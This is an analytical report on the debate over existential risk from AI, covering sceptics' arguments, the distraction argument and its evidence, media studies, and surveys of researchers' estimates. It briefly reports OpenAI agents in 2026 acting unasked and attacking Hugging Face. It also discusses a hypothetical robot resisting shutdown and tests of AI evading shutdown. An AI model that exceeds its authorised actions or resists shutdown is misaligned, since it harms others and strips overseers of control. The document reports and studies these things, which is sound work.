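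David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He argued that pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, whereas the leading models had stayed close together. This counts against a sudden takeover by a single laboratory's system, but it has less bearing on the general danger, because several companies could develop dangerous systems at about the same time. In October 2025 he questioned Anthropic's motives, accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

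The investor Marc Andreessen gave the fullest reasons of the four, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, he argued, but AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asked what observation would prove the pessimists wrong. The standard answer to the toaster comparison is the coffee robot, which could resist being switched off without being alive or having a survival instinct. Andreessen's demand for a test is fair, and some pessimists have been slow to meet it. But it applies equally to his own claim that people will stay in control, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did something nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do.

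Other investors have questioned the motives of people who give warnings. Brad Gerstner, the head of Altimeter Capital, spoke that September of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought were hiding a political agenda, CBN reports. Mowshowitz wrote in October that personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety had become the other side's main strategy. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* offers a more thoughtful criticism of the messengers. It objects that broadcasters treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they build the technology, while giving little time to critics such as the linguist Emily Bender. Skill at training models does not prove skill at forecasting the fate of civilisation, which is a reason to give less weight to both Hubinger's number and Huang's reassurance.

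### Sceptics who fear other dangers

Few of the reasoned sceptics would accept Trump's word "hoax", which covers every danger from AI. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unsupervised AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Richards and colleagues think a flawed AI system in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions. They reject extinction by superintelligence as a global priority partly because they believe focusing on it draws attention away from harms already happening.

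Gary Marcus doubts that AI will cause human extinction but wants strict rules for it, and he has held both positions since before most politicians took an interest. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, and two months later he sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing and asked for safety reviews before companies release their models widely. He has long considered language models unreliable, which alarms him because companies are putting them in charge of things that matter.

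Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, goes further than Marcus. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, he was relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence, partly because the ceiling on intelligence might not be very high. He fears instead that a handful of companies will wield extremely powerful AI while the public grows feeble. He therefore supports taxes, regulation and a pause in AI development. He also wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, which is the work Hubinger leads at Anthropic.

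## The case that the debate attends to the wrong harms

Casper's fear of a few companies with too much power resembles an older complaint about the debate on AI risk. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with, after a facial-recognition program wrongly matched her photograph to a suspect. Many researchers who study cases like hers think such harms get too little attention, and that talk of extinction makes this worse.

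### Harms already happening

The best-known of these critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); Alex Hanna, its director of research; Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a February 2024 opinion article in Scientific American, Hanna and Bender list harms from AI that include wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Much of the article is about work. They say that management software deprives people of wages they are owed, that companies train models on the work of artists and writers without paying them, and that employers lay off staff and then rehire them for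 less to correct the software's output.

Gebru, Bender and two co-authors had objected in March 2023, when the pause letter cited their research. According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, people who talk about machines escaping control overlook the officer who trusted a computer's match and the company that sold the program.

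Hanna and Bender also deny that language models can reason, and compare them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions at random. The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim hard to defend. But their argument about present harms doesn't depend on it, because a program that can't reason can still get an innocent person arrested.

### Three claims in one argument

The charge that talk of extinction hurts the people AI already harms is usually called the distraction argument. In June 2023 Whittaker complained of a "ghost story" that served to "hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Before ChatGPT was released, some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract people from pressing current issues.

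The argument combines three claims:

1. Attention is limited, so people who spend more of it on one subject have less for others.
2. Extinction talk takes attention from present harms in particular.
3. Policy follows attention, so harms that people discuss less get weaker laws.

Attention is limited in some places, since a newspaper has one front page and a legislature sits for only so many days. Richards and colleagues, who doubt that AI could cause extinction, add that people's attention tends to gather on the same subjects because they take cues from one another. But the total attention that AI receives isn't fixed. An article about extinction may displace one about wrongful arrests or one about football, or it may lead someone who had never thought about AI to read about both extinction and wrongful arrests.

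Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in more detail. In their version, talk of extinction distracts by encouraging hype and investment, by letting executives dominate policy discussions, by letting companies frame those discussions around the future, and by drawing legislators' attention to systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence that it has any of these effects. The release of ChatGPT, for instance, is a simpler explanation for the surges in both investment and fear. They accept, however, that some trade-offs between present and future risks are real.

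On the role of executives, they answer that rich companies dominate policy in many industries, usually while playing down the risks. According to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Bender and Hanna argue something more specific in their book *The AI Con*, that tales of doom make AI seem so powerful that the public must entrust its fate to the people who build it. Such tales could have this effect even if companies did not promote them for gain, as some critics allege they do. In September 2026, however, the warnings led several senators to propose restraining AI developers.

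### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 to test whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries about AI (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited different participants for each study through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

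Each study had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: existential risks from AI, immediate risks, or benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they instead asked how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. They asked all three questions in the last study.

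The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. The final column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential harm: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
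| Existential harm: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential harm: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harm: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate harm: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
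| Immediate harm: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Of the seven results about immediate harm, six are increases, though only one of those is statistically firm. The seventh is a 0.42-point drop in how serious participants in the second study thought immediate harms would be. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The third study's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one of 0.42 points. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

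These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs, but they show much less about institutions. Participants could give every harm the highest rating, whereas editors have limited space, so an article about extinction takes the place of another article. The control group read nothing, so the experiments didn't measure the effect of that replacement. The researchers also didn't test editors, foundation officers or legislators, or expose people to such headlines for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

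Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### What newspapers emphasise

Editors' choices are easier to observe. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study found 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI and used a language model to sort the harms into categories, so one article could count in several. Societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal matters and rights in 32.9%. Discrimination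 and bias alone appeared in 13%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

On these figures, if every article that mentioned existential risk had dealt with discrimination instead, discrimination's share of coverage would have risen from 13% to about 20% at most. The critics would have welcomed that increase, but coverage of extinction plainly did not crowd out every other subject.

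The count has weaknesses. The model's labels matched those of human coders only moderately well, the sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, and a passing mention counts as much as a front-page story. The sample also ends almost two years before Coxon's resignation, after which extinction almost certainly had a much larger share for some weeks.

Much of the evidence for an alarmist press concerns headlines and tone in early 2023. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis that found British headlines from those months were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. But *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, found more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures. Part of the negative tone may also have little to do with AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found North American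 coverage unusually cautionary, but the difference shrank substantially after allowing for the more negative tone of news there.

An outlet's political leaning also affects which harms it covers and what it means by "discrimination". In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a closer study of American outlets by the same three researchers, found discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI harms and 24.9% of left-leaning outlets' articles. But the right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour, while the left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software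 that turned down applicants of colour and about Woodruff's arrest. More coverage of discrimination would therefore not always mean more coverage of the discrimination that Gebru and Bender study.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors press reports of AI incidents and hazards. It observes that these reports seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Growth in ordinary business and product news is at least as likely to explain the fall as coverage of extinction, since little of the coverage before 2025 was about extinction.

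### Does policy follow attention?

Critics can point to several cases in which policymakers turned their attention to catastrophic risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the British summit of November 2023 and SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, as signs that existential risk plays a growing part in policy debates. The White House Accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, and its promises concern dangerous abilities and hacking rather than biased hiring or unpaid wages. The EU postponed the duties it imposes on uses such as hiring but let its powers over general-purpose models take effect.

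There are as many examples on the other side. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting, among other things, that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as harmful. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, he also signed several bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. People who fear catastrophe make the opposite complaint. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), existing rules deal piecemeal with matters such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety, and don't address AI as an existential threat. Both sides are choosing examples, and a systematic count of bills and parliamentary debates before and after the spring of 2023 would be a better test.

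The timing of events provides a rougher test. If extinction talk were holding back action on present harms, that action should have picked up when the talk died down, which on Amodei's account happened after 2024. Instead, in 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order, including its provisions on bias and jobs, and moved against state AI laws, while the European Commission proposed the delay to the EU's rules. Protections against both kinds of harm weakened at the same time. One change of president is weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that opponents of regulation have hindered the critics more than people who warn of extinction have.

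Policy does sometimes follow attention, though. Voters' worries led Trump to give ground on child safety and electricity prices, and both are present harms.

### When people who fear catastrophe dismiss present costs

Environmental harm can be neglected too. Amodei, for example, uses a footnote to list water use among the public's misplaced concerns. Data centres take a small share of most countries' water, but they can still worsen shortages in a town whose wells are running low. Their demand for electricity is harder to dismiss, since in Ireland they used about a fifth of all metered electricity in 2023. Newspapers had hardly exaggerated environmental harm. In the sample that Allaham and colleagues collected, it appeared in about a quarter as many articles as existential risk did.

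Such dismissals can come from arithmetic as well as carelessness. If even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction is worth millions of lives, as in Gowers's calculation, then preventing wrongful arrests seems less important, however many there are. But by the same reasoning, a city should close its fire brigade and spend the money on asteroid research. Governments have separate departments for their many duties, and a rule barring police from arresting anyone on a computer match alone would take nothing away from alignment research.

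Hanna and Bender make a similar mistake when they call the extinction scenarios "imaginary". Whether they are right depends on what future AI systems could do, and evidence about wrongful arrests can't settle that. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to a *Nature* editorial that made the distraction argument. The paper asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

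### Shared remedies and separate ones

Some measures would help against both kinds of harm. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including systems that help people tell real media from synthetic. Hanna and Bender complain that nobody can check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 because the company won't describe its training data. An inspector with a legal right to see how a developer built and tested a model could check both whether it is racially biased and whether it could help someone with biological weapons.

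Reducing present harms may also lower the risk of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news would cope badly with an engineered pandemic. Campaigners against extinction might also gain politically from attending to nearer harms, since message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggest that harms such as lost jobs do more to raise public concern.

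The remedies differ over whom the law should bind. Laws such as California's SB 53 apply to the developers of the largest models, so they don't cover a small company that sells face-matching software or the police force that buys it. TIME reports that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. A hiring program that rejects a thousand qualified people one at a time may never produce an incident serious enough to report.

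Technical priorities differ too. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which might help job applicants but would do little to prevent a loss of control. A pause in training larger models would not stop the use of existing surveillance cameras. Strict licences for frontier developers might make an accident less likely, but many critics who focus on present harms want the dominant companies to have less power, and would share Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such restrictions.

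A safeguard against one harm can cause another. To teach a model not to produce violent or abusive text, companies need people to read and label such text. Hanna and Bender describe this work as repetitive and often traumatic, and say companies give it to gig workers and contractors in a global race to the bottom on pay. If a government demanded stronger guardrails without protecting these workers, it would make the models safer but harm the workers.

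## What AI researchers believe and why they differ

People on every side of the dispute say that AI researchers agree with them, and they often cite surveys as evidence. In an early example from 2016, MIT Technology Review published two articles a few weeks apart that gave opposite accounts of what the experts thought.

### One survey, two headlines

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press coverage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was overdone. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers, on his behalf, asked 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for years of significant work in the field, when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the research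 group AI Impacts.

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell pointed out in their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that the same answers would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

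They preferred Bostrom's own survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe. But an outcome can be bad on balance without killing anyone, and human-level machine intelligence is a much lower bar than superintelligence. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) defines it as AI that can do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human".

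Etzioni was wrong to treat figures about timing as evidence about danger because, as Dafoe and Russell argued, a distant date doesn't make a technology safe. His figures still help people judge how much time they have to prepare, since anyone who expected superintelligence after 2041 could reasonably think society had longer than Hinton now gives it.

### Four rounds of the same survey

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers directly about the dangers of AI, in a series led by Katja Grace. It contacts people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It drew on two conferences at first and has drawn on six publication venues since 2023.

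| Answers collected | Researchers | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first round, in 2016, AI Impacts asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes and gave human extinction as an example. Since 2022 it has also asked how likely respondents think it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the medians in the last three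 rows are answers to that question. The question covers both outcomes, so someone who answers 10% may be thinking mainly of a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

The means are much higher than the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest round, gives 18.3% for December 2024. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their median is 5% but their mean is 17.2%. The answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. "Researchers put the risk at 5%" and "researchers put the risk at 16%" are both accurate reports of that survey, because the first uses the median and the second the mean.

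Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between the last two rounds, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Across three versions of the question, just over half of respondents (51%) gave at least 10% in December 2024, compared with 38% to 51% a year earlier, depending on the wording. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Part of the change could also come from the lower response rate, since a different mix of people may have replied.

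AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. The respondents had answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so their answers were not a reaction to that summer's events.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. An AI researcher's enthusiasm therefore doesn't prove that the researcher sees no danger.

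### What the wording does

AI Impacts randomly assigns survey respondents different versions of a question to measure how much the wording matters. One version covers human extinction or disempowerment caused by any advance in AI, and another covers only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet in 2023 the median estimate was 10% for the narrower version and 5% for the broader one, probably because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

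Wording has an even larger effect on dates. Respondents in December 2024 gave 2042 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2098. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The format of the answer also matters. In 2023, people asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

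The most troubling example comes from an experiment published in 2023 by Karger and colleagues. They first showed respondents the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that nobody has yet replicated this result, and that a person who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also says that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers' 5% is a typing error, but the experiment still suggests that many people have no settled estimate and work one out when asked.

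How a survey defines "catastrophe" can change its headline result as much as the form of the answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. Its 272 participants put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if development continued as usual. This sounds far more alarming than anything in the AI Impacts surveys, but the examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. The participants also thought practical safeguards would make the harm less severe, although they still put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for several risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality,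 and the concentration of power.

### Who answers

At least 85% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 and 2024 never replied, and those who did might be unusually worried about AI. To guard against this, AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each, and its 2023 invitation described the survey as about "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up.

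It also looked separately at respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This is strong evidence that activists did not produce the headline figure, because people don't usually spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote a cause they have hardly considered. But it also makes the figure less credible as a forecast. If people who have thought little about the subject give the same median as specialists, expertise may have had little effect on the number. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

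Selection could also push the answers down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may contain too many optimists because people who expect a technology to do great good are more likely to make a career of it. Portfolio notes that researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

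In the autumn of 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that people with something to say were more likely to accept, so the interviews show that serious fear exists inside the laboratories but not how common it is.

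*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' answers agree with the researchers', but this adds very little evidence because models learn from what people have written, including articles about earlier surveys.

### "Only 3%"

A survey by University College London (UCL) seems to contradict all of this. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers named existential risk. One of the researchers presented the result to a wider audience in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline continues "Our survey suggests not".

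The survey was very large. In June and July 2024 the UCL team wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers on a public repository and analysed 4,260 completed responses. It gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everybody who started the survey. The people whose answers it analysed were about 4% of those invited. The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for one answer. The commonest were these:

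| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |

Existential risk ranked much lower, at 3.4%. However, the team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, and AI Impacts' question would cover much of both. Together the three could make up as much as 8.4% of answers, just behind misinformation. Merging only these categories is a little unfair, because malicious use and misuse would come to about 20% if they were merged too. Either way, most of the researchers named something other than a loss of control.

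Naming a danger as one's greatest worry is different from estimating its probability. Few parents would name fire as their greatest worry about their child's school, but nearly all would want the school to have fire alarms. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10%, regard the spread of fake videos as certain, and answer "fake videos". Karanam's headline therefore overstates the survey's result. The UCL survey is good evidence of which dangers are foremost in researchers' minds, but provides almost no evidence of how likely they think the others are.

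The AI Impacts figures for December 2024 fit this explanation. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In both surveys, more researchers worried about misinformation than about machines escaping control, and in the second, many took both seriously.

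The two teams disagree more deeply about what researchers can tell us. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability treats scientists as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts answers that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that informed guesses are better than unspoken ones. The surveys, however accurate the forecasts in them are, have also disproved the once-common claim that nobody who works on AI fears extinction.

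### Faster or slower

Researchers who see a serious risk do not all want to slow down. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked which pace of worldwide progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. A slower pace and a faster one each got 34%, and 29% chose the current pace. Support for a much slower pace had grown only from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more about research, with 72% wanting more or much more work on AI safety.

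Opinion may have shifted since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Slowing the most advanced systems is narrower than slowing AI in general, and a researcher who builds medical software could support the first and oppose the second. Some of the difference from 2024 may therefore come from the question, but the Hugging Face attack and two pauses at OpenAI probably changed some opinions too.

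### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

These surveys record what researchers think without explaining why people with similar training disagree so widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the numbers. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. He then asked how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers to four of them show where the groups part:

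| Statement, shortened | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

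People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that they could be switched off and that the risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field describes two worldviews, one of AI as a controllable tool and one of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The same division separates Andreessen, who compares AI to a toaster, from Russell, who describes a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off.

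But the two worldviews are tendencies, and many researchers hold parts of both. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and a correlation that weak leaves room for many people to mix the two worldviews. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views if they thought the chance of catastrophe was 2% but often read that it was 20%.

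The UCL survey suggests that researchers also differ because they disagree about whether AGI will arrive at all. About half thought it inevitable and a quarter did not. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of the first group and 1% of the second, which worried far more about hype. Yet the researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible, so expecting AGI seems to frighten some people and excite others.

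### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field's most quoted finding is that the least concerned researchers knew the least about AI safety. He asked about several of the field's concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which overstates how unfamiliar it was. He also asked about scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among researchers familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

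Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, getting sceptics to read the research would do more for AI safety than publishing another open letter. His data fit this explanation, but they fit at least two others about as well.

Concern about AI risk may lead researchers to learn about AI safety, since people who find an idea ridiculous rarely study its vocabulary. People who know the most astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than most, but few would conclude that astronomers doubt it because they haven't read enough. Astrology is a much weaker subject than AI safety, but the same correlation between familiarity and belief would appear in both.

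The safety researchers in the sample may also account for much of the pattern. They made up 9.3% of respondents, about ten people at most, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did his study. Their job requires them to know the concepts, and they presumably chose it because they were worried. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity explains only about 5% of the variation in opinion. If the safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's five-step familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference to anybody else's opinion, the whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.18, given a typical spread of answers.

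Self-selection affected who took part. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been keener to do so. People concerned about AI risk are also more likely to attend events about it, and a public event at Harvard shows how strongly this can distort a sample. Before it began, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

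Field included a small experiment, which can separate these explanations better than a correlation can. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to rule out chance. This is only limited evidence against the idea that sceptics change their minds as soon as they meet the arguments. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

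AI Impacts' much larger sample also counts against Field's explanation. If unfamiliarity caused most of the scepticism, researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines should have given clearly lower estimates than the rest, but the medians were the same. Thinking about those effects is not quite the same as knowing the technical literature, so Field could still be partly right. Better explanations of AI safety would probably change some minds, though most of the disagreement would remain.

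### What happened when the two sides argued

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, held a tournament that gave both sides far more time to consider the arguments than Field did. The 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of correct predictions), spent months debating threats to humanity and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Few had changed their minds by the end, when the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

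The institute then ran a smaller study in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply. Half were specialists worried about AI, and half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read each other's arguments and worked together to find out where they disagreed. Afterwards the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups had listened to the other side at length, so neither ignorance nor a lack of contact explains the gap.

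The participants also looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between the two groups by only about one point. The groups made fairly similar forecasts for the years up to 2030 and disagreed mainly about what would come later. The sceptics started from humanity's long record of survival and expected gradual change, while the worried group started from the arrival of something more intelligent than people, which has no precedent. More news about AI does little to settle which starting point is right.

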